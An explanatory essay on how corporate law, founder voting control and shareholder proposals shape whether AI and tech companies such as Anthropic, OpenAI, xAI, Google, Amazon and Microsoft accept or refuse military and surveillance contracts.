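Suppose the directors read the same advice and vote yes. They record in their minutes that the work may prevent attacks, that the agency would otherwise buy from a less careful supplier, and that the revenue will pay for safety research. The statute protects this decision just as well, and a judge would not ask which of the two votes balanced the interests better.

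The people under surveillance could not sue under this statute, and neither could employees, customers or campaign groups. Under Section 365, directors owe them no duty based on their interest in the public benefit or in the company's conduct. They could still sue under another law, such as a privacy statute, if the company had broken it.

Only shareholders can enforce the balancing duty, and they need a minimum stake. At an unlisted PBC, plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares. At a listed one, they need 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. The $2 million figure therefore applies at any listed company worth more than $100 million. At the imaginary lab, worth $600 billion, 2% would be $12 billion, while $2 million is about 0.0003% of the company. An investment fund could easily meet the $2 million minimum, and so could twenty employees with $100,000 of shares each.

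An ordinary derivative suit takes only one share, so the statute makes it slightly harder to sue over the public benefit than over most other things. The threshold would keep out an activist with a handful of shares, but at a very large company it would hardly hinder anyone with serious money. A bigger obstacle for a shareholder who wanted the lab to refuse a contract is having to show that the board's vote to accept it was uninformed, conflicted or senseless.

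### Joining and leaving

A company can start as a PBC or become one later by amending its charter. Delaware's original act required holders of 90% of the shares to approve a conversion, and two thirds to approve a return to ordinary status. It also gave shareholders who objected to a conversion the right of *appraisal*, which let them have the company buy them out at a value set by a court. In 2015 the legislature lowered the 90% requirement to two thirds.

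In 2020 the Delaware legislature removed the special votes and the special appraisal right. The section on both appears in the 2017 Delaware Code but not in the 2020 code. A company now becomes a public benefit corporation, or gives up the status, the way it makes most other charter amendments. The board proposes the change, and holders of a majority of the outstanding voting shares approve it.

The old two-thirds threshold was especially hard for listed companies to meet. Unvoted shares count as votes against, and many small shareholders never vote, so a board could fall short even if hardly anyone objected. In February 2021, about half a year after the amendment, Veeva Systems, which makes software for drug companies, became the first listed company to convert. Its charter names the benefits of making the industries it serves more productive and creating good jobs, which few shareholders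 would see as a threat to their interests.

The amendment also made it easier to give up PBC status. The board must propose the change and the shareholders must approve it. This protects the status when the two disagree, but it does little if one person controls most of the votes and can replace the directors, or if investors and directors both decide that the mission has become too expensive. A company that wants the status to last can write a higher voting threshold into its charter.

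### The first ruling on directors' duties

Nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs are listed or plan to be soon, according to the law firm Weil. Yet for thirteen years no Delaware court ruled on the duties of PBC directors. The first decision came on July 29, 2026, and concerned MPower Financing, an unlisted student lender.

MPower was short of cash in early 2025 and risked breaching the terms of its debt. Two of its lenders offered new money on terms that would raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. A committee of independent directors hired advisers, looked for other offers and accepted the lenders' offer. Other shareholders sued, relying on the *Revlon* duty, which requires directors to seek the best price for shareholders when selling control of a company.

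Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that this duty does not apply to PBC directors, because a board cannot pursue price alone and also balance three interests. He left open whether courts should review such sales more strictly than other PBC decisions (Greco and Guarnera, 2026, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*). He did not need to decide, because the directors met the test in section 365, which was enough to dismiss the case.

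The ruling is somewhat reassuring for an AI developer with usage limits. If its board has decided to sell the company and the highest bidder plans to drop the limits, an ordinary corporation would have to favor that bidder, but a PBC could accept a lower offer from a buyer who would keep them.

But the case was a weak test of the balancing duty. The shareholders conceded that the committee was independent and complained only that it had not searched widely enough for a better financial deal. They did not argue that it had neglected students or MPower's stated public benefit. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026) note in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that this was one reason they lost. The ruling gives little idea of how a court would decide a case in which shareholders accused a board of sacrificing the public benefit for profit.

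### What permission is worth

The PBC statute lets a board put its principles ahead of profit but almost never requires it to. Consistent with that reading, Anthropic and OpenAI were both Delaware PBCs when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's "any lawful use" term and OpenAI accepted it. Neither board would have had much to fear from a lawsuit over the statute's balancing duty.

Defenders of the form reply that permission matters a great deal to directors who worry about being sued. Directors take legal advice before expensive decisions, and a cautious lawyer may tell an ordinary board to find a business reason for refusing a contract or else sign it. A PBC's lawyer can tell the board it may refuse because the work is wrong. Wachtell Lipton (2026), a law firm that advises many large companies, wrote after the MPower ruling that PBC directors "can and must" balance the other interests against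 the shareholders'.

Public benefit status makes little difference to most refusals, since the business judgment rule already protects an ordinary board that can give any plausible commercial reason. It helps more when the refusal is so expensive that no commercial reason is believable, when the company is for sale, or when the directors want to give their real reasons in public. It might also help inside the boardroom, because a director who wants the contract could no longer argue that the law requires the company to take it. No one knows how often that happens, because boards seldom publish their arguments.

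The word "must" also has some practical effect. Greco and Guarnera advise PBC boards to record in their minutes that they considered each of the three interests. A board that follows this advice has to discuss the people a contract would affect, a discussion an ordinary board could skip. But executives sign most contracts without asking the board, and discussing a contract does not oblige anyone to refuse it.

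The statute also doesn't stop shareholders of a PBC from voting out directors whose balancing they dislike. For a director at a listed company, being voted out is probably a more realistic threat than being sued.

### xAI's fourteen months as a benefit corporation

Musk's company X.AI Corp. was formed on March 9, 2023, according to Nevada's business registry, SilverFlume (2023). The Decoder reported that it had incorporated as a benefit corporation with the purpose of creating a "material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". The Nevada Revised Statutes' *Benefit Corporations* uses this phrase to define the general benefit that every benefit corporation in the state must pursue. A company can add specific benefits of its own, but this wording is not specific to AI.

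Nevada's rules are stricter than Delaware's in some ways. Directors must consider a longer list of interests, including employees, customers, the community and the environment. The company must report every year instead of every two years, and must measure itself against a standard written by an independent organization. Under the statute, the board prepares the report, although The Decoder described this as an assessment by an outsider. Directors do not have to put any interest first unless the company has said it will give priority to a specific benefit. They do not owe damages if the company fails to produce the benefit.

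Giving up the status is also harder in Nevada than in Delaware. Two thirds of the votes in every class of shares must approve it, including classes that normally have no vote. A minority of investors can therefore block the change if they hold more than a third of any class.

By May 2024 xAI had given up its status as a public benefit corporation. It made no announcement, and the change became public only in August 2025. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time of the change, accusing it of abandoning its founding mission. If xAI followed the statute, investors in every class must have approved the exit by the required supermajority, which shows that such a rule protects a mission only if enough shareholders want to keep it.

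Giving up the status ended xAI's duty to report and its shareholders' means of enforcing the public benefit. It also made later deals easier, because a merger that ended the status would otherwise have needed the same two-thirds vote in every class. xAI bought Musk's social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX, his rocket company, acquired xAI's parent on February 2, 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) treats both acquisitions as transactions between companies under common control.

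### Who controls Grok now

xAI's model, Grok, therefore belongs to an ordinary Texas corporation, whose directors have no public benefit to balance against profit. SpaceX set the price of its first public shares at $135 on June 11, 2026, and expected trading to start on the Nasdaq the next day, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). It raised $75 billion, a record for the United States, at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, as The Daily Record's *Musk’s SpaceX prices record $75B IPO at $135 a share* (2026) reported.

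The public bought Class A shares in SpaceX, which have one vote each. Class B shares have ten votes each and elect a majority of the board. Musk has about 82.4% of all the votes, according to Fortune (2026), and he is chairman, chief executive and chief technical officer. Only the Class B shareholders can remove him from the board or from his posts as chairman and chief executive. He controls their vote, and investment fund overseers complained in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026) that he can be fired only if he votes against himself. SpaceX also uses Nasdaq's exemptions for controlled companies, which do not need a majority of independent directors.

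SpaceX's directors could object to a military contract, but Musk can replace them, so they could not hold him to their objection for long. Outside shareholders have no more power to make him accept a contract he dislikes. Suing him could also be difficult, because Texas lets companies require shareholders to hold 3% of the shares before bringing a derivative suit, and 3% of SpaceX would be worth about $53 billion at its offering price. At a listed Delaware PBC, investors with $2 million of shares could at least ask a court whether the board had considered the public.

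All of Grok's known Pentagon work came after xAI dropped its public benefit status. In July 2025 xAI, Google and OpenAI each signed a prototype agreement with the same $200 million ceiling as Anthropic's. Biddle (2026) obtained the paperwork through a lawsuit and reported on it in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The stated aim was to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", and the planned uses ranged from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting".

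xAI signed its more sensitive agreement in February 2026, the month of the SpaceX merger. It accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful use" standard and agreed to put Grok on classified systems, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Claude had been the only model available on those systems, so the deal gave the Pentagon a possible replacement while it was threatening to drop Anthropic. Officials admitted, however, that replacing Claude would be very difficult.

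The relationship has grown since. Edwards (2026) reported in *SpaceX in Negotiations With DOW Over AI Computing Capacity* that in July 2026 SpaceX was negotiating to supply the Pentagon with data center capacity for running AI models. On August 31 the Pentagon added Grok to GenAI.mil, a platform meant for more than three million military and civilian staff and contractors. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that this version of Grok can handle sensitive but unclassified data.

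Benefit status would probably not have prevented any of this. Nevada's statute would have required xAI's directors to consider how military work affects society, but they could have done so and still signed a contract. Anthropic was a PBC when it accepted the same kind of prototype contract in July 2025. If xAI had kept the status, it would have had to publish a yearly account of its effect on society, and its shareholders could have gone to court if it did not.

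## Google: founder votes and the Project Maven contract

SpaceX's ten-vote shares follow a pattern that Google did much to spread among technology companies. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, took it public in 2004 with *dual-class shares*, some of which carry more votes than others. They held a majority of the votes throughout the company's later decisions about military work. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract that thousands of its employees opposed, and it published a pledge not to build AI for weapons. It dropped the pledge in 2025, and a year later it agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for any lawful purpose.

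### Ten votes a share

The public bought Class A shares with one vote each, while Page, Brin and other early owners held Class B shares with ten. Page explained why in Google's *Founders' IPO Letter*, part of the prospectus. He wanted to make the company harder to take over, and he thought outside pressure too often led companies to sacrifice long-term opportunities to meet quarterly expectations. He said similar shares had helped the owners of the New York Times, the Washington Post and Dow Jones stay committed to serious news when results fluctuated. He warned that new investors in Google would have "little ability to influence its strategic decisions" by voting.

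Under the motto "Don't be evil", the founders also wrote in the letter that doing good things for the world would serve shareholders better in the long term, even if Google gave up some short-term gains. They added that the dual-class structure would help Google meet its responsibility to the world. Delaware's courts accept the kind of justification the founders gave, that ethical conduct eventually benefits shareholders. But the letter gave nobody outside the company a way to enforce the promise.

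If a group owns a fraction *f* of a company's shares, and its shares have ten votes each while all others have one, the group has 10*f* / (10*f* + 1 − *f*) of the total vote. It has half the vote when 10*f* equals 1 − *f*, so *f* is 1/11, or about 9.1%. With 5% of the shares it would have 34% of the vote, and with 20% it would have 71%.

Right after the 2004 offering, Page, Brin and the chief executive, Eric Schmidt, together controlled 37.6% of the votes. The letter predicted that the founders' control would grow as shares changed hands. A Class B share normally turns into a Class A share when its owner sells it, so each Class B share sold by another early investor removes nine votes from the total and raises the founders' percentage.

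New voting shares have the opposite effect, diluting the founders' control. Google paid employees in stock and sometimes bought companies with it. In 2012 it announced a class of shares with no vote, now called Class C. Google's *2011 Founders' Letter* explained that routine dilution would otherwise undermine the dual-class structure. A columnist in The Independent called the founders arrogant and complained that they could now never lose their voting majority, although they owned less than 17% of the company.

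By April 2026, Class B made up 6.9% of the shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, and carried 58.9% of the votes, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings. Class B is 12.55% of the shares that can vote, and applying the formula to that figure also gives 58.9%. Page had 27.4% of the votes and Brin 25.3%. BlackRock, the largest outside owner in the filings, had 2.5%. Neither founder had a majority alone, so the other shareholders could decide a vote if the two disagreed.

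### The drone contract

Project Maven was a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, partly to help find targets. Google competed with Amazon for a place in the program and signed an 18-month contract in September 2017. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, was trying to break into the government cloud market, which Amazon and Microsoft dominated, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

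Google told its employees that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. Its defense sales team put the whole deal at $25 million to $30 million, with $15 million going to Google over 18 months, in an email quoted in Engadget's *Google's military AI drone program may be more lucrative than it said* (2018). The Intercept (2019) reported that senior executives saw the potential for $250 million a year. The emails also described Maven as "directly related" to a cloud contract worth billions. VentureBeat (2018) reported speculation that the cloud contract was JEDI, a plan to move much of the military's data to a commercial cloud for $10 billion over ten years.

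News of the contract came out in March 2018. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and keep the company out of the business of war. According to Brown, the letter cited the principles in the founders' 2004 letter. At least a dozen employees resigned.

Brin defended the work in May, telling employees that the world would be better off if militaries dealt with Google and not only with traditional defense contractors, Fortune (2018) reported. On June 1 Greene told her staff there would be "no follow-on to Maven".

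The employees had asked Google to cancel the contract, but Google let it run until March 2019. Greene gave a commercial reason for not renewing it. She said Google would not choose to pursue Maven now because the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to a Gizmodo report quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018).

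Six days later Google published its AI Principles. They ruled out weapons whose main purpose is to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance that violates international norms. Kelleher (2018) criticized the pledge as vague in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, and the wording left a good deal of room for military work. Software that sorts drone footage arguably has another main purpose, even if the results help someone choose a target. The Arms Control Association noted that Google also said it would keep working with governments and armed forces in other ways.

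Later in 2018 Google dropped its bid for JEDI. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) attributes this to the new principles. Turner was a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI lab, until he resigned over its Pentagon work. Missing approvals may also have been an obstacle, since the leaked emails described the Pentagon as "fast-tracking" Google's clearance for cloud work. JEDI was worth about $1 billion a year, much more than Maven, but Google gave up only a chance of winning it, against competitors with more government business.

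### Back to the Pentagon

Google never left defense work completely. In 2019 some employees complained that it was indirectly supporting AI projects for the Pentagon and the police with money and technology, according to The Intercept (2019). Management also became less tolerant of protest. In 2024 Google fired more than two dozen employees after protests against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract that Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* describes as supporting Israeli surveillance and military operations.

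On February 4, 2025, Google announced new AI Principles without the bans on weapons and surveillance. The announcement, co-written by Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis, cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", as quoted in the newsletter Memorandum.

According to Turner, Hassabis has since told employees that the principles "haven't changed". The test now seems to be whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. Turner objects that a promise to weigh each case is not a principle. The change made it harder to hold the company to its principles, because in 2018 an employee could point to a weapons contract and say that it broke the rules, whereas management now applies the test in private and almost any contract can pass it.

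Five months later Google signed a prototype agreement with a $200 million ceiling, one of four that the Pentagon's AI office announced in July (CDAO, 2025). The documents Biddle obtained show that Google also agreed to advise the Pentagon on AI strategy, brief it on the "AI tactics and techniques of adversaries" and lead seminars on responsible AI. The money was trivial for Alphabet, since the full $200 million spread over two years would be $100 million a year, or about 0.025% of its 2025 revenue of $403 billion. HigherGov, a contracts database, lists just under $2 million for the same agreement, which may be the amount the Pentagon initially committed.

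In December 2025 Google became the first supplier of AI models to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. It signed a classified agreement with the Pentagon on April 27, 2026, two months after Anthropic refused similar terms. The Pentagon's AI chief confirmed the deal, according to CDO Magazine's *Google Signs Classified AI Deal with Pentagon* (2026).

Under the agreement, the Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful governmental purpose". The contract, as quoted by Transformer, states that without suitable human supervision the models "should not be used for" autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. But it gives Google no right "to control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, pointed out that "should not" places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon.

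Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own (Axios, *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). Bullock told Nolan (*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026) that Google's Pentagon contract would require it to remove a technical safeguard that blocked a lawful use. OpenAI's published terms don't settle whether OpenAI would have to do the same.

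Google says it has the same red lines as OpenAI. In a statement in Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, it called providing access to its commercial models on standard industry terms a responsible way to support national security. Outsiders know the contract only from leaked passages, so clauses they haven't seen could strengthen or weaken these limits. In September, Biddle was still waiting for the government to release Google's classified agreement.

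Google still turns down some work. Turner reports that the company stopped bidding for a drone contract after an internal ethics review. Reviewers can judge a project like that in advance because its purpose is clear, but under an agreement that covers any lawful use, they may never find out what the Pentagon does with the models.

### Why the employees lost this time

Turner spent about two months trying to prevent the deal. He collected some 250 signatures on a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. He also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and a review body to monitor them. Hassabis referred it to two senior policy staff, and Turner never received their assessment. Senior managers kept assuring him that Google would not sign an "all lawful use" deal.

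In late April more than 600 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reject all classified work. About 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed it openly, according to IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed*. (These directors were managers, not board members.) Google signed the deal anyway, and its staff learned of it from the news. The letter later reached about a thousand signatures, a quarter as many as the Maven letter.

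The protests continued after the deal but do not appear to have changed the contract. Google DeepMind's British staff voted to unionize (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). A Google director resigned in June, according to *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026). In October the BBC spoke to several more people who had left Google DeepMind or were about to (BBC report quoted in Slashdot, 2026, *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military*). Dean left in August, but there is no public evidence that the Pentagon deal was the reason.

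Employees had much less bargaining power than in 2018. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened workers' position and that companies now hoped AI might replace some engineers. She also said Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven, which made it harder for employees to organize.

Management also had more to fear from refusing than in 2018, when Google risked losing a small contract and its prospects of larger ones. By April 2026 the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation that shuts a supplier out of covered contracts, and OpenAI and xAI had already accepted terms like those the Pentagon offered Google. Some officials still hesitated to rely on Google because it had backed out of Maven, according to a New York Times report that Turner quotes. On May 1 the Pentagon named Google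 among eight companies with agreements for AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

### What the founders and the board did

Executives were the people publicly associated with each decision. Greene pushed for government business and announced the end of the Maven contract, Hassabis co-wrote the post that dropped the pledge, and employees addressed their letters about the classified deal to Pichai.

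In 2018 Page was Alphabet's chief executive and Brin its president, so both founders were managers as well as owners. Brin's defense of Maven is the clearest evidence of either founder's views. Shortly afterwards, Greene announced the end of the contract. Brin may have changed his mind or accepted a decision he disagreed with. The published accounts do not show which, and they contain even less evidence of Page's views.

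No published minutes show whether Alphabet's directors approved the Maven contract, the decision to end it or the AI Principles. The Columbia Journalism Review noted that Schmidt, who was still a director, also sat on a Pentagon advisory board. That made him well informed about the military and possibly sympathetic to it, but it does not show that the board discussed Maven.

The company's filings show that the board's executive committee, which consists of Page, Brin and Pichai, did not meet in 2025. The risk and compliance committee did not exist until October, eight months after Google dropped the pledge, and it met once that year. The full board or another committee may have considered the change, but there is no public record that either did.

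Turner's proposal gives some idea of how one employee saw the board. His draft would have let the review body take a dispute to Alphabet's board if a large majority of the body's members agreed. He considered this one of the less important provisions, which he expected to give up in negotiations. He concentrated instead on Pichai and the executives who might persuade him.

Page and Brin could have intervened at any stage, because together they can elect or remove the directors who oversee Pichai. Neither is known to have publicly opposed dropping the pledge or signing the classified agreement.

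### How the other shareholders voted

Alphabet held its annual meeting on June 5, 2026, less than six weeks after the classified deal. It had filed the ballot on April 24, three days before the deal. None of the ten shareholder proposals on the ballot was specifically about military customers. The closest asked for a report on gaps in how the company governs the data of users and cloud customers. The board opposed all ten proposals, and they all failed.

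Alphabet does not publish results by share class, so *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates how the other shareholders voted by assuming that every Class B share voted with the board. The proposal to give every share one vote got 3.85 billion votes in favor and 8.50 billion against. Excluding the 8.36 billion Class B votes leaves about 145 million against and raises support from 31.1% to 95.9%.

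| Shareholder proposal, June 2026 | Support as voted | Estimated support without Class B |
|---|---|---|
| One vote for every share | 31.1% | 95.9% |
| Report on oversight of data used for AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Report on data privacy governance | 6.0% | 18.5% |
| AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | 11.5% |

These estimates are, if anything, too high, because they would be lower if any Class B holder abstained or supported a proposal. Even at these estimates, none of the AI and privacy proposals would have passed if the founders' votes had been excluded. Most outside investors wanted more power over Alphabet, but there is little sign that they would have used it to restrict sales to the military. A proposal about the classified agreement itself might have done better.

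Investors argue that dual-class shares weaken accountability, because the people who own most of a company bear most of the cost of its mistakes but cannot replace the directors responsible. One version of the equal-vote proposal, in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, objected that Page and Brin had 52% of the votes while owning less than 11% of the stock. It asked the board to phase out the extra votes and suggested doing so over seven years. Alphabet's board replied in 2026 that the structure gives it strategic flexibility and that shareholders have other safeguards.

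The founders' votes also protect individual directors. John Hennessy, the board's chair, won 85% support in June, but an estimated 54% without the Class B shares. A director who thought a military contract was wrong would have little to fear from outside shareholders, but only as long as the founders agreed.

Dual-class shares have not deterred buyers of newly listed stock. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Among all companies that listed that year, 41% did, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. According to his figures in Lichtenberg, newly listed technology companies with dual-class shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years since 1980, while those with a single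 class have trailed by 2.4 points.

These returns do not prove that founder control makes companies more valuable. Founders can demand extra votes most easily when investors are eager to buy, so the best companies may be more likely to have founder control. Three years is also a short time to judge an arrangement that has lasted 22 years at Google. But the returns suggest that founders of a promising company can keep control without lowering its share price much. In October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus under which its founders would also control the outcome of most shareholder votes.

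### Did founder control make the difference?

Google's history seems to suggest that founder control does not make a refusal last, and it offers only weak evidence that founder control makes one possible. A board without controlling founders could also have let Maven lapse, because the contract was small and the business judgment rule would have protected the directors. The pressure to drop it came from employees, while one of the two founders publicly defended the work. There is also no sign of a shareholder revolt in 2018 that the founders had to outvote.

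The founders' votes may still have made it easier to give up the JEDI bid. At a company without a controlling shareholder, an investor unhappy about losing a chance at $10 billion could have threatened to replace directors. Nobody could credibly make that threat at Alphabet without Page's or Brin's support. That protection might matter a great deal in a costlier dispute, but neither refusal in 2018 seriously tested it.

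The second part is better supported. Google's two founders held a majority of the votes both when the company adopted the weapons pledge and when it dropped it. One could object that Brin had favored military work all along, so the founders may have wanted to return to it. In that case their control did last, but it preserved their own preferences rather than the promise to staff.

The pledge was also easy to remove because it was a company policy on a public website, which executives could rewrite without asking shareholders. If Google had put a ban on weapons work in Alphabet's charter, removing it would have taken a shareholder vote. Page and Brin had enough votes to approve the change themselves, but they would have had to vote on the record.

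## Microsoft and Amazon: shareholder votes on government customers

Nobody at Microsoft or Amazon has voting power like Page's and Brin's at Google. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, controlled about 16% of its votes in 2019 and has sold shares since. Microsoft's largest owners are investment funds. Outside investors could win any vote at either company if enough of them agreed. Activists have repeatedly put forward shareholder proposals about sales to police forces, armies and immigration authorities, but all have failed. Yet Amazon stopped selling facial recognition to American police in 2020, and Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit in 2025.

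### How a proposal gets on the ballot

Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires a listed company to print a qualifying shareholder's proposal, at the company's expense, in the proxy statement it sends out before the annual meeting. The proposal and its supporting argument can total up to 500 words, and the board usually prints a reply urging shareholders to vote against it.

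A shareholder can file a proposal after holding at least $2,000 of stock for three years, $15,000 for two, or $25,000 for one. These thresholds are low enough that small religious orders and campaign groups can put proposals to a vote of investors who own hundreds of billions of dollars of stock.

These votes are nearly always advisory, because the SEC's rule lets a company leave out of its proxy statement any proposal that would be improper under state law, such as an order to cancel a contract. Shareholders therefore write their proposals as requests, usually for a report. A board can ignore a request that wins a majority, but its directors may then lose support at the next election.

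A company can also leave a proposal off the ballot if it concerns the company's "ordinary business". Deciding what to sell and to whom is ordinary business, so a strict reading would exclude every proposal about government customers. The SEC makes an exception for proposals that raise significant social policy issues, provided they do not try to micromanage the company. In 2021 its staff began judging significance by an issue's importance to society at large. In February 2025 they went back to judging it by the issue's importance to the particular company, which made proposals easier to exclude.

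A company can generally exclude a shareholder proposal if shareholders have voted on much the same subject in the past five years and support in the latest vote was below 5% after one attempt, 15% after two, or 25% after three or more. A campaign can therefore continue for years without winning, as long as its support meets these rising thresholds.

### Amazon and facial recognition

In May 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) revealed that Amazon was selling police forces Rekognition, software that can match a face against a database of photographs. Some Amazon employees wrote to Bezos the next month asking him to stop. In July the ACLU used Rekognition to compare photographs of members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs, and it wrongly matched 28 members. Amazon objected that the ACLU had set the threshold for a match too low, and kept selling to the police. That October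 Bezos said the country would be in trouble if large technology companies turned their backs on the Pentagon.

Amazon shareholders voted on two proposals about the software in May 2019, after SEC staff refused to let the company exclude them. The first was a request for the board to stop selling facial recognition to governments unless it concluded, after an independent evaluation, that the technology did not contribute to civil rights violations. It got 2.4% of the votes. The second was a request only for an independent study of the risks, and it got 27.5%. Bezos presumably voted with the board, so support among the other shareholders was somewhat higher.

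At least nine in ten of the votes for the study therefore came from investors who did not vote for the ban. They may have thought management should choose the customers, or wanted to know more before deciding. Either way, the board could see from the results that many investors were worried about the product and hardly any wanted to stop the sales. The proposed ban also received less than the 3% of the vote then needed to resubmit it.

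Related proposals for further study won about a third of the vote in 2020 and 2021 and about 40% in 2022, but support fell over the next two years. Amazon's board opposed the proposals throughout.

On June 10, 2020, Amazon announced that it would not let police use Rekognition for a year, to give Congress time to regulate the technology. It extended the ban indefinitely in 2021. Amazon's shareholders had voted two weeks before the announcement, but the more likely cause is a Minneapolis police officer's killing of George Floyd on May 25 and the protests that followed, because two other companies also pulled back that week. IBM said on June 8 that it was leaving the general facial recognition business, and Microsoft said on June 11 that it would not sell the technology to American police until there was a national law.

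Employees and investors had objected for about two years without stopping the sales. They may still have influenced what Amazon did when the protests came, because its executives already knew which product critics wanted withdrawn and had heard the arguments against it. Giving up the sales also cost Amazon little. One early customer, a sheriff's office in Oregon, was paying about $7 a month.

The moratorium was narrower than what the filers had asked for in 2019. It covered the police rather than governments in general, and Amazon did not say whether it applied to federal agencies such as Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE).

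### Microsoft's army headsets

In November 2018 Microsoft won a contract worth up to $479 million to adapt HoloLens, a headset that overlays digital images on the wearer's view, for American soldiers. The following February a group of employees asked the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the president, Brad Smith, to cancel it. The employees objected that the army wanted the headset to make soldiers more lethal, and said they had not agreed to develop weapons when they joined the company.

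Nadella refused within days. He said Microsoft had decided on principle not to withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedoms. Smith had already told employees with ethical objections that they could ask to move to other work. Far fewer people signed the letter than the 4,000 who had opposed Project Maven at Google, and Microsoft had much more money at stake. In 2021 the army awarded Microsoft a production contract worth up to $21.9 billion over ten years. The headset had technical problems, however, and the defense company Anduril took over the program in 2025.

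Nadella's answer was about who the customer was, but when Microsoft later turned against part of its work for the Israeli military, it cited what the military was doing.

### The Israeli intelligence unit

According to Fortune, the Associated Press reported in early 2025 that the Israeli military's use of commercial AI products had risen nearly 200-fold after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. In its first response, a statement that May, Microsoft (2025) said it had interviewed dozens of employees, hired an outside firm, and found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. It conceded that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

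On August 6 The Guardian reported that a military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store phone calls recorded through mass surveillance of Palestinian civilians. Microsoft opened a second review nine days later. That month current and former employees and local activists set up an encampment at Microsoft's headquarters.

Microsoft promises customers that it will not look at their data, so the reviewers worked from the company's own records, including financial statements and emails. They found evidence in the amount of Azure storage the Israeli defense ministry was using in the Netherlands and in its use of AI services. On September 25, 2025, Smith told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had disabled specified cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry. The unit was Unit 8200, part of Israeli military intelligence.

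Smith gave two reasons why Microsoft could do this. Its standard terms forbid the use of its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and like any company, he wrote, "we decide what products and services to offer to our customers". The Pentagon rejected the second claim a few months later in its dispute with Anthropic. Smith did not mention the board, so it is unclear whether the directors approved the decision or were only told about it.

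Microsoft's refusal was limited. Smith said the company would keep helping to protect Israel's cybersecurity, and investor campaigners count at least 635 Israeli military subscriptions that are still active. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF’s access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Amazon did not respond to the newspaper.

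No shareholder is known to have sued Microsoft over the decision, and its share price barely moved. Investors had little reason to react. GeekWire's *Microsoft shareholders invoke Orwell and Copilot as execs tout generational moment* puts Microsoft's revenue for the fiscal year that had ended in June at more than $281 billion, and the services Microsoft cut off must have been a tiny part of that. The customer was also a foreign ministry, which could not shut Microsoft out of American government contracts. The case is good evidence that a listed company with scattered owners can refuse part of a government's business, but it is little evidence of what those owners would do if the refusal were expensive.

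The Guardian's reporting did more than the investors or the protesters to bring about the decision. Smith thanked the newspaper for using sources with information that Microsoft could not get. Employees had raised similar concerns since 2024, but campaigners say Microsoft fired four who took part in protests in 2025. A year after the encampment, organizers still wanted Microsoft to cut all ties with the Israeli military, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

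### The vote that followed

About 60 shareholders had filed a proposal on July 1, 2025, five weeks before The Guardian's story. They asked Microsoft to report on how well its human rights checks prevented customers from misusing its AI and cloud products. Together they held just over $80 million of stock, according to their briefing *Risky Business* (2025), or about 0.002% of the company.

Microsoft's board opposed the proposal. But a month before the meeting, the company sent investors *Additional Proxy Materials* (2025) announcing stronger human rights checks and a new portal where employees could report concerns about how it develops and sells technology.

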